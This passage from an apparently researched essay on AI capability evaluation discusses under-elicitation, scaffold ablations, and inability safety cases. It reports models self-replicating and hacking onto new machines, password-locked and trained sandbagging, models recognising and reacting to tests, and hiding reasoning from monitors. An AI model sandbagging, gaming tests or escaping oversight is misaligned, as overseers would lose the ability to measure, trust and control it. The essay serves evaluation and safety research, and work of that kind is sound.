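A sharper dispute is whether models could already copy themselves when their developers reported that they could not. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) put 32 models into the same general-purpose scaffold and gave each agent ten trials. Eleven of the 32 agents produced a separate, working copy of themselves at least once, and the best agents succeeded in seven of their ten trials.

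OpenAI and Google DeepMind had found that their models could complete only a few of the steps involved. Pan and colleagues suggest that those tests did not bring out the models' full ability. They argue this mainly because the models they tested rank well below OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.0 on public leaderboards. If weaker models can complete every step, the stronger ones may have failed because of how they were tested.

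But the tasks were different. Pan and colleagues tested the complete process on their own servers with a simplified login service, whereas some of DeepMind's tasks involved setting up software on a commercial cloud. The *Gemma 2* paper reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 25 of 45 intermediate milestones on the DeepMind tasks, up from 16 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but neither model finished any of the ten challenges. Pan and colleagues also changed the planning prompts in the scaffold. Their success could therefore come from an easier setting, a better scaffold or both.

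They could not test o1 or Gemini in the same way, because a model needs access to its own weights to copy them. They acknowledge that the companies had published too little about their scaffolds to settle the question. A direct test would run the same model on both sets of tasks in both scaffolds. Some of the 21 agents that never succeeded may also have had the ability, since a model with a 26% chance of success would still fail all ten independent trials about 5% of the time.

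Later tests found rapid improvement. The AI Security Institute's RepliBench measures, in simplified settings, skills a model would need to replicate itself. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

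*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, May 2026) describes another Palisade experiment, in which agents broke into computers, installed copies there and used the copies to continue the attack. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives success rates of about 5% for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and 81% for Opus 4.6. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open model, Qwen, instead. The researchers had instructed the agents to replicate, so the experiment tested their ability to do so, not their inclination.

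Both series compare older models with newer ones. They are good evidence that the ability has grown, but they don't show whether the companies' 2024 tests missed it in the models of that time.

### More effort with the same model

The cleanest way to measure underestimation is to improve the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it.

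Their scaffold made one attempt at each fault and stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The leading scaffolds used more computing power and often built in knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for locating a fault, writing tests and trying again. The 29-point gap therefore partly reflects work that might not carry over to other tasks. It is also the gap between one simple scaffold and the best scaffold from many competing teams.

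Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% with little elicitation and 87% with the best elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. This is much closer to the higher forecast. A tester relying on the lower forecast would have underestimated what models could do a year later.

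AISI saw the same gap on an earlier version of this benchmark and tracked it over time. The best outside scaffolds gave the largest advantage in late 2024, when they raised success by almost 40% over a simple ReAct agent. Until then, a new model in the simple scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since begun to narrow, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, whether the benchmark has too few hard tasks left, or whether scaffold designers haven't caught up with the latest models.

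AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold for hacking tasks, changing the prompts, the command-line tool and the agent's structure for long tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points over AISI's previous best scaffold. AISI's best scaffold reached 25% success with only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

AISI's result is stronger evidence about dangerous tasks than the XBOW comparison, because AISI held the model constant and ran each agent at least ten times. But AISI describes the tasks as a development set, so some of the gain may come from tuning the scaffold to them.

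### Published results that describe old models

Readers can underestimate current AI even if every test was sound when it was run. Gringras and Salahshoor collected 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI to compare the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test.

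The typical paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best, a wider gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In just over half of the abstracts, the conclusions were about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models with full text available, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

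The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. If the estimated dates are often too late, they make the models look more outdated than they were. Authors who report dates may also choose models more carefully.

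Most of this gap can be closed only by testing a different model, so it is not an elicitation gap. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how several shortcomings could compound with an example in which a weak model with poor tools and a poor scaffold retains about 12% of the best available performance. They calculated the 12% by multiplying the losses as if they were independent, rather than measuring it, and four of the factors also include a change of model. They also cite METR's 2024 work as showing that elicitation matters much more than the version of the model. But in the 195-task study, post-training mattered about as much as a new model generation, and METR's own scaffolding mattered less.

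Gringras and Salahshoor did not audit dangerous-capability tests, which companies normally run on new models around the time of release. They also stress that an outdated test may still have reached the right answer. But a reader who cites the 2024 result for Gemini 1.0 as a fact about AI today is making the mistake they describe.

### What sets the size of the gap

The largest gains came from post-training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning behind InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute by a factor of more than 3,900, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Post-training helps most when a raw model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't do what the user asks. Most testers now receive models that have already had this training, so they should expect smaller gains from it. Fine-tuning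 on a particular dangerous task can still reveal abilities that testers miss when they only use prompts.

Feedback also changes how much a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues ran agents on five benchmarks outside hacking under two conditions. Agents learned whether each answer was correct in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. Being able to submit again helped on every benchmark, and knowing whether an answer was correct helped most on expert-knowledge questions and software repair. In their hacking tests, which are among the most recent measurements on a dangerous task, agents always learned when they had succeeded. This is reasonable because a real attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. In a test that allows one answer and gives no feedback, an agent may lack information that an attacker would have.

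More computing power raises many scores, as the token-budget experiments showed, but the best way to use it depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that making several separate attempts helped most on plain question answering and least on tasks where the agent changes a computer system step by step, building on its earlier work. Results also depend on how the tester summarises repeated attempts. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, describes tests of AI research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro's average was below the human baseline, but its best runs on two tasks beat the best solutions written by human experts. Someone who can pick out the good results would get more from the model than its average suggests.

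The last factor is how much effort has gone into elicitation. AISI acknowledges that it often can't fine-tune the models it tests and doesn't always build a special scaffold for them. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 55% with little elicitation and 66% with the best. The 11-point gap is a third of the one they forecast for software repair, and they think this is probably because far fewer people had worked on Cybench. METR's 8 points followed a serious attempt to improve the agent, so they are better evidence of a small gap than the 11 points on Cybench, even though METR's tasks were mostly harmless.

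## What do tests that rely on prompting alone miss?

A scaffold ablation changes what surrounds the model but not its weights, so it is a prompting-only test, however elaborate the scaffold is. Such tests can miss abilities that the model has but that none of the tester's prompts brought out, as well as abilities that it lacks but would gain from modest training.

### Hidden and trainable abilities

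Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give informal definitions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill. For translating French words, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

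A model's ability can be hidden unintentionally. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

In the notation used earlier, with S for expected success,

tester's best score ≤ max S(m, h, b) ≤ max S(m′, h, b).

The middle term is the best that the unchanged model could do in any feasible scaffold and budget. The right-hand term also allows for every model m′ that an attacker could make by training m, including m itself with no training. The gap on the left is hidden ability and the gap on the right is trainable ability. (Greenblatt and colleagues would leave out scaffolds that supply the skill.)

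Which gap matters depends on who might misuse the model:

| Who might use the ability | Hidden ability | Trainable ability |
|---|---|---|
| A user who can only send prompts | Yes, if they find the right prompt | No |
| A customer who can fine-tune the model through the developer's service | Yes | Yes, within the limits of the service |
| Anyone who downloads published weights | Yes | Yes, given the skill and computing power |
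| A thief who steals the weights | Yes | Yes, given the skill and computing power |
| The model itself, acting against its developer's wishes | Yes | Not without further training |

### Password-locked models

Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden ability, which makes it hard to study how well testers can find them. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore made their own. They trained a model on two kinds of example:

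- a problem on its own, paired with a weak model's answer
- a problem with a password around it, paired with a strong model's answer

The resulting model does well when it sees the password and otherwise imitates the weak model. For programming problems, the researchers trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, whenever the password was missing. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

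Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

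The method failed, or worked only partly, in several situations:

- On code critiques, where the model had to explain what was wrong with a program, fine-tuning never reached the score the password gave. The model probably couldn't imitate the reference answers well.
- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama-7B, scores rose above Llama's own but often stayed far below the true level, however many demonstrations the researchers used.
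- Training on a field where the model had not been holding back did little to restore its performance elsewhere.

Weak demonstrations would become a bigger problem as models improve. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any person or model available to the tester, nobody can write demonstrations good enough to reveal it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic, in its own dangerous-capability tests, had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those tests can rule out less.

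A tester without good demonstrations may still be able to recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. In one version, the model produced 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. If the locked model is right 20% of the time, a round yields about 128 correct answers, more than enough to fill the batch. At 0.1%, a round yields fewer than one on average, so the batch consists almost entirely of wrong answers picked at random.

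In the experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost performance on programming and critiques. It did worse on mathematics, where the imitated model was so poor that the locked model rarely found a good solution to learn from. A tester would have the same problem with a hacking test that gives credit only for a complete attack.

These were small models from 2024 with a simple rule built in, and naturally hidden abilities may be harder to reach. In a toy experiment, unlocking models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired it later. Still, the main result shows that one training example can be enough to bring out an ability that ordinary prompts miss, which is a serious problem for tests that rely on prompting alone.

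### Blind tests for sandbagging

A model could also underperform on a test on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind exercise at AISI to see whether testers could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless they saw a password. The other three were benign, though two of those had harmless quirks meant to attract suspicion. A blue team of three or four people, who did not know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80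 hours with training allowed.

The table gives the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

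The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training access and two with it. Calling all five benign would have been correct for three. After the first phase, the team was confident that only one model should be deployed, and it chose Cedar.

Even the one correct verdict in that phase was partly luck. The team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a set of reasoning problems, where Oak was not sandbagging. It also suspected the hacking tasks, because better prompts had raised Oak's score on them by 8 percentage points, or about six of the 78 tasks. Testers often see gains of that size with models that are not sandbagging, as METR's and AISI's scaffold improvements showed.

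Training removed the underperformance much better than prompting did. Training on one correct demonstration of a test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The blue team caught Cedar this way but ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, where later analysis found it would probably have worked. The demonstrations had to come from the test in question. Training on other tasks, where the model was not sandbagging, was ineffective, much as Greenblatt and colleagues had found, and training the model not to refuse was also ineffective.

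But the same demonstration sometimes also raised the scores of benign models. A jump after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging, even though the higher score is a better estimate of what it can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, but they treat detecting it as an unsolved problem.

The team also had probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also gave false alarms on harmless quirks, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues judged probes more promising than reading transcripts.

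Oak's underperformance depended on a small detail of how the scaffold presented its tools, so a seemingly minor change to the scaffold could have changed its hacking score a lot. A surprisingly low score is also poor evidence of sandbagging by itself. On one simple game, the small reference model scored 97%, better than some much larger models, so an honest large model could easily have looked as if it was sandbagging.

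The exercise was small, with one blue team and ten models across the practice and final games. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same Llama model. The red team had also trained the behaviour in directly, so there was no reasoning about it for the blue team to find. A model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt and resist the training that worked here.

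### How often models suspect a test

A model that chose to underperform only on tests would first have to recognise that it was being tested, and current models often consider that possibility. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Citing this research, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

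Written reasoning may also reveal less than it used to. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved only those that would take about 6 minutes. If a model can do that much mathematics without writing it out, a tester can't assume that a decision to hold back would appear in the transcript. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to do so over very long texts. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being instructed to.

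Models' awareness of being tested has not risen with every release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less of this awareness than Claude Sonnet 4.5 when nobody had raised the subject.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model that suspects it is being tested behaves differently as a result. Anthropic looked for this effect in its audits of Claude by examining the models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's pipeline linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

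Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tried to measure the effect at OpenAI. They compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests with how they handled similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test was measuring moved their results substantially in opposite directions.

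In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found a stronger reaction to a simpler cue in a programming environment built to tempt models into shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the share from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

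All of these studies concern conduct, such as taking shortcuts or ignoring warnings. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test is not necessarily worse at hacking. But the studies show that a sentence in the prompt about a task's purpose can change what a recent model does, so testers running an ablation should keep such wording identical in both versions of the scaffold.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

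When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can train the model however they like, so a test that relies on prompting alone misses the main threat. OpenAI accepted in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous test of an open model should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, the company therefore tried to make the larger version as dangerous as possible.

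In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to train the model to stop refusing, and then to train separate versions to do better at biology and at hacking.

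The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version fell short of experts. OpenAI had judged its o3 model to be below its High threshold, and the fine-tuned version did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the rest.

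Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, but its score on the hardest set rose only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. They also tried other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful runs and a scaffold that chose the best of several proposed actions, but none added more than four points. They estimate by extrapolation that the model would need about 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the hardest set.

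Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's gain to the removal of refusals and to the web browser, neither of which helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and the browser turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of the hacking failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. The model had already had a great deal of training in working as an agent, so a small amount of extra training on hacking made little difference.

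OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, and the company released it. The study is good evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the model in 2025, because the testers had better training methods than almost anyone outside the leading laboratories. But it doesn't establish the most the model could do. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, and that splitting the work among several agents might have improved the results. A small gain for this model also doesn't imply a small gain for a newer one that is already good at hacking.

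### What fine-tuning leaves open

Greenblatt and colleagues stress that fine-tuning doesn't measure what a model gains from tools or a better scaffold, so testers who fine-tune a model still need to compare scaffolds. On high-school hacking exercises, changing only the scaffold raised GPT-4o's score by about 53 points, and fine-tuning would not have removed the original scaffold's ten-action limit. Training in one scaffold can even lower a model's score in others, as it did for one coding model described earlier.

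Another objection is that fine-tuning can teach an ability instead of revealing it. The number of examples is a rough guide to which happened. One demonstration of a hacking exercise can't teach the whole skill, so if the score rises sharply afterwards, the model probably had most of the skill already. After thousands of examples, the tester can no longer tell. Improvement after one demonstration doesn't prove that a model was deliberately hiding the ability, though. The benign models also improved after one, and the example may just have made the task or the expected format clearer.

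Whether training teaches a model an ability or reveals one it already had matters more for some threats than for others. If the worry is that someone will download the weights, the distinction matters little, because cheap training gives the attacker the ability either way. If the model stays on its developer's servers and customers can only send prompts, an ability that took thousands of examples to instil is weak evidence of what those customers could do.

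The more practical obstacle is that outside testers such as AISI often can't fine-tune the models they assess. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators also need access to models' internal workings to counter the models' awareness of being tested. Giving more people that access creates a security risk, and so does training a version of a model to be dangerous. OpenAI kept the weights of its fine-tuned versions private.

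### When prompting is enough

A prompting-only result is enough when the model crosses the capability threshold. If an agent breaks into the test network with ordinary prompts and without cheating, the tester can already conclude that it has the capability, and fine-tuning can only further support that conclusion.

A low score needs more support. It can be adequate for a model whose weights are well protected and whose users can't fine-tune it, if the tester used a version that rarely refuses, tried several good scaffolds with large budgets, and found scores far below the threshold. The remaining risk is a hidden ability, which testers can look for with little effort by briefly training the model on a few correct demonstrations. That check becomes more important as models get better at recognising tests, because more prompting is unlikely to show whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

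A low score from prompting alone is not enough if the model's weights are published, customers can fine-tune it freely, or a capable thief could plausibly steal it. The tester then has to estimate what the model could do after the training an attacker could afford. A scaffold ablation contributes little to that estimate, since an attacker could also train the model to use the component that had hurt its performance.

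## What may be inferred from a lower score?

A success on a dangerous task shows that the model can do it, if the agent didn't cheat. A failure is evidence of inability only to the extent that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. In the opening example, where adding a memory lowers the score from 35% to 20%, the lower bound on the model's ability stays at 35%, the best score so far. The drop may still raise or lower the tester's estimate of what the model could do beyond 35%.

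### How much a failure should change a probability

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of network, and puts the probability at 30% before the test. The test gives an able model a 40% chance of showing its ability, and a model without the ability always fails. Out of 100 such models, 30 are able and 18 of those fail, along with all 70 of the others. The probability that a model is able, given that it failed, is therefore 18/88, or about 20%. In general,

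P(able after a failure) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)],

where p is the probability before the test and d is the detection rate, the chance that the test reveals the ability in an able model. With a detection rate of 90%, a failure would lower the probability from 30% to about 4%. Getting it below 1% would take a detection rate of almost 98%.

A success can also mislead. If the detection rate is 40% and cheating or a lucky guess lets 5% of the models without the ability pass, a success would raise the probability that a model has the ability from 30% to 77%, and a failure would lower it to 21%. But a tester can often confirm a success by reading the transcript and ruling out cheating, whereas a failed run rarely allows such a firm conclusion.

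Suppose the tester then tries a second, weaker scaffold, and the agent fails again. If it would detect only 10% of the able models that the first scaffold missed, the probability that the model is able falls from 20% to about 19%. A scaffold that does well on its own can add just as little. If two scaffolds each detect 40% of able models and their failures are independent, two failures reduce the probability to 13%. If both fail on the same models, perhaps because they share a faulty terminal, the probability stays at 20%.

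Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Likewise, several scaffolds that one team builds around the same prompts and tools provide less evidence than the same number of scaffolds built independently.

All of this depends on the detection rate, which testers seldom know. Kaur proposes measuring it with a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability, and reports that almost no laboratory publishes the result. The password-locked models described earlier could serve as controls. If a test found the hidden ability in nine out of ten of them, the estimated detection rate would be 90%. But with so few controls, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. At 55%, a model that failed the test would still have a 16% probability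 of having the ability, instead of 4%. The controls must also resemble the model under test, and a model locked with a simple password may not.

### When a worse scaffold raises the estimate

An agent attempting ten hacking tasks might solve tasks 1, 2 and 3 with scaffold A, and tasks 3 and 4 with scaffold B. B scores lower, 20% against 30%, but an attacker who can try both scaffolds would solve four tasks. Testing B therefore raises the estimate of what an attacker could do from 30% to 40%.

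Two different quantities are involved:

- the best-scaffold score, which is the highest average that any one scaffold reaches over all the tasks (30%)
- the per-task-best score, which uses the best scaffold for each task and then averages over the tasks (40%)

The per-task-best score is never the lower of the two. It is the better guide to an attacker who cares about one target and can tell when an attack has worked, because that attacker can keep switching scaffolds until one succeeds.

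However, the extra task may only reflect the extra attempt. An agent with a 25% chance of solving each of ten tasks will, on average, solve 2.5 of them in one run and 4.4 in at least one of two runs with the same scaffold. An attacker can benefit from either a second attempt or a second scaffold, so the 40% is still relevant. But to show that B adds more than another attempt would, the tester has to give A the same number of attempts.

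*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one model, alias2-mini, in several scaffolds on 33 tasks from Cybench. Scaffolds based on Claude Code and Codex each solved 15. A small scaffold called GCAI solved only 10, but two of those were tasks that none of the other three scaffolds in the main comparison solved. Together the four solved 17, so the Claude Code and Codex scaffolds must have solved the same 15 tasks. The whole gain from combining scaffolds therefore came from GCAI, which solved five fewer tasks than either of them.

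Each scaffold ran only once on each task, so a second run with Codex might also have added a task or two. GCAI had an advantage because the automatic process that wrote it kept changes that raised its score on Cybench training tasks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work partly at a security company that was presenting its own system for combining scaffolds.

On larger sets of tasks, scaffolds can differ more in which tasks they solve. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds with the same model on software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, while 184 were solved by at least one of the five and only 52 by all five.

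An attacker can also adapt a scaffold to a single target. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own scaffolds while playing unfamiliar video games with detailed feedback. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 with a fixed scaffold to 77.5 with one it could revise for each game, under the same limit on actions. These results come from games rather than network attacks, but a scaffold with a mediocre average score may likewise be a good starting point for one particular attack.

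A large drop can also raise the estimate because it shows how sensitive the agent is to its scaffold. Suppose the true scores of possible scaffolds follow a bell curve around 30%. The best of ten will average about 35% if the standard deviation is 3 points, and about 45% if it is 10 points. A tester who sees scores of 35% and 20% has some reason to suspect the wider spread, and therefore to expect that somebody will find a scaffold that scores well above 35%. Two scores are too few to measure the spread reliably, but they hardly justify lowering the estimate.

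### Selection by luck

Trying many scaffolds can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, whichever of four scaffolds it uses. The four scores will scatter around eight tasks by chance. If the outcomes are independent, the best score will average 10.6 tasks, or 26.6%. This bias is usually called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse (*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, 2026).

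The bias affects the rate more than the individual successes. If the winning scaffold solved a task that no other did, the agent has still solved it once. But the tester can't conclude that the scaffold will solve 26.6% of similar tasks, because on new tasks it will average 20% again. Rerunning it on the old tasks removes the luck of the original run, but not any advantage from fitting the scaffold to those tasks.

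This can create a false drop in an ablation. Testers often choose the best of several scaffolds as their baseline and then add a part to it. In the example, the baseline's recorded score is 26.6%, so a new part that does nothing will appear to lower the score by 6.6 points on average. To avoid this, the tester has to run the baseline again alongside the new version and discard the score used to select it.

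Such optimism seems common when AI models search for better scaffolds. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), models rewrote agents' scaffolds, checked candidates on one set of tasks and submitted a final version to be scored on a hidden set. In 115 of the 162 runs with a check, the final version scored lower on the hidden tasks than the best score from the search. Ursekar and colleagues note that the hidden tasks may have been a poor match for the others, so selection may not explain all 115 cases.

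Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran a stricter test on command-line tasks. An automatic process tuned a scaffold on 45 tasks and chose the best version using another ten. On 34 held-out tasks, the original and chosen scaffolds both averaged 63.2% across three models. When they used the same tasks for tuning and testing, five attempts with evolving scaffolds solved 79.0%, but five attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0%. Much of the apparent gain from better scaffolds came from having more attempts.

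### Human adversaries and deployment inputs

How hard a tester has to try depends on what the result is meant to rule out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two aims that testers often pursue with the same techniques.

Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model by building scaffolds or fine-tuning it. A red team stands in for the adversary, and the estimate holds if the team is at least as capable. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which would have more labour and probably more skill than all the lone terrorists likely to misuse the model. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the red team can repeat the test with it. This works as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers. Once the developer releases them, no red team can stand in for everyone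 who might improve the model in later years.

In generalization-bounding elicitation, testers try to determine whether something the model encounters in deployment might unlock dangerous behaviour that it did not show in the test, even without a skilled adversary. For instance, a model might underperform when it suspects it is being tested, but not when it is working inside a company. Testers need reasons to think that their methods would overcome whatever is holding the model back, and comparing the skills of two groups of people does not provide such reasons.

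Redwood Research lists several things that might keep a model's score below its real ability, even if the model was trained to be always helpful. The model might sandbag, retain some aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate what a human would do when another approach would suit it better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training an agent on human demonstrations could make it worse. Redwood also argues that models at the time of its post were barely capable of the reasoning that targeted sandbagging requires. This is less reassuring now that models often consider whether they are being tested.

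A scaffold ablation contributes to the first of these aims, since each version is another thing a red team has tried. It contributes much less to the second. The model receives a tester's prompts in a tester's environment with or without the memory, so neither run includes cues that appear only in deployment.

### Limits of inability arguments

Developers sometimes use low scores in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual steps of an inability argument:

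1. A red team identifies the ways in which the model or its users could cause unacceptable harm.
2. It designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do in order to cause that harm.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
4. The fine-tuning is good enough to bring out the relevant abilities.
5. The model will remain incapable while it is in use.

A lower score in an ablation supports only the third step, and only weakly, because it shows a failure without fine-tuning. The other steps need separate support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists possible flaws, including evidence that similar test methods have missed an ability before, and tests whose designers assumed from the start that AI lacked the ability.

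An inability argument can also be indirect, which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines as showing that a model lacks some skill the dangerous action requires. Google DeepMind argued in this way that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The company claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an adequate understanding of its own situation, and that its tests showed Gemini did not have both.

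Six outside reviewers spent three months examining that argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they dispute the claim that severe harm requires such stealth. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. If the reviewers are right, even a perfect test of stealth would not have established safety. They also could not tell whether "AI model" in the argument meant the language model alone or included its scaffold, memory and tools. If it meant an agent whose memory happens to hurt its performance, the argument would no longer hold once somebody removed the memory.

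Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that behavioural tests can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts from its context while it works.

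They make a partial exception for misuse, where testers only need to find everything that attackers could get a model to do. This is possible if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities, for example because only the testers can fine-tune it. They consider this realistic against amateurs but doubtful against states, and they thought the tests of 2024 were very unlikely to achieve it. The testers also lose this advantage if the attackers steal the weights.

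They make no such exception for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had discovered or knew how to demonstrate in fine-tuning. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion formally. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability. A safety case that relies on behaviour alone must therefore assume that the model cooperates.

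Redwood Research, by contrast, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. But it means a bound that rests on further arguments about the red team and the model, and it accepts that those arguments can fail, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Barnett and Thiergart are right that failures can't prove inability, but they go too far in saying that a failure is not by itself strong evidence of it. If the detection rate is high, it is, since a fall from 30% to 4% is strong evidence. However, the detection rate is hard to know. Testers can estimate it for ordinary under-elicitation with positive controls, but no control can show how well a test would detect a model that hides its abilities more skilfully than anyone can imitate.

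### When a low score does reassure

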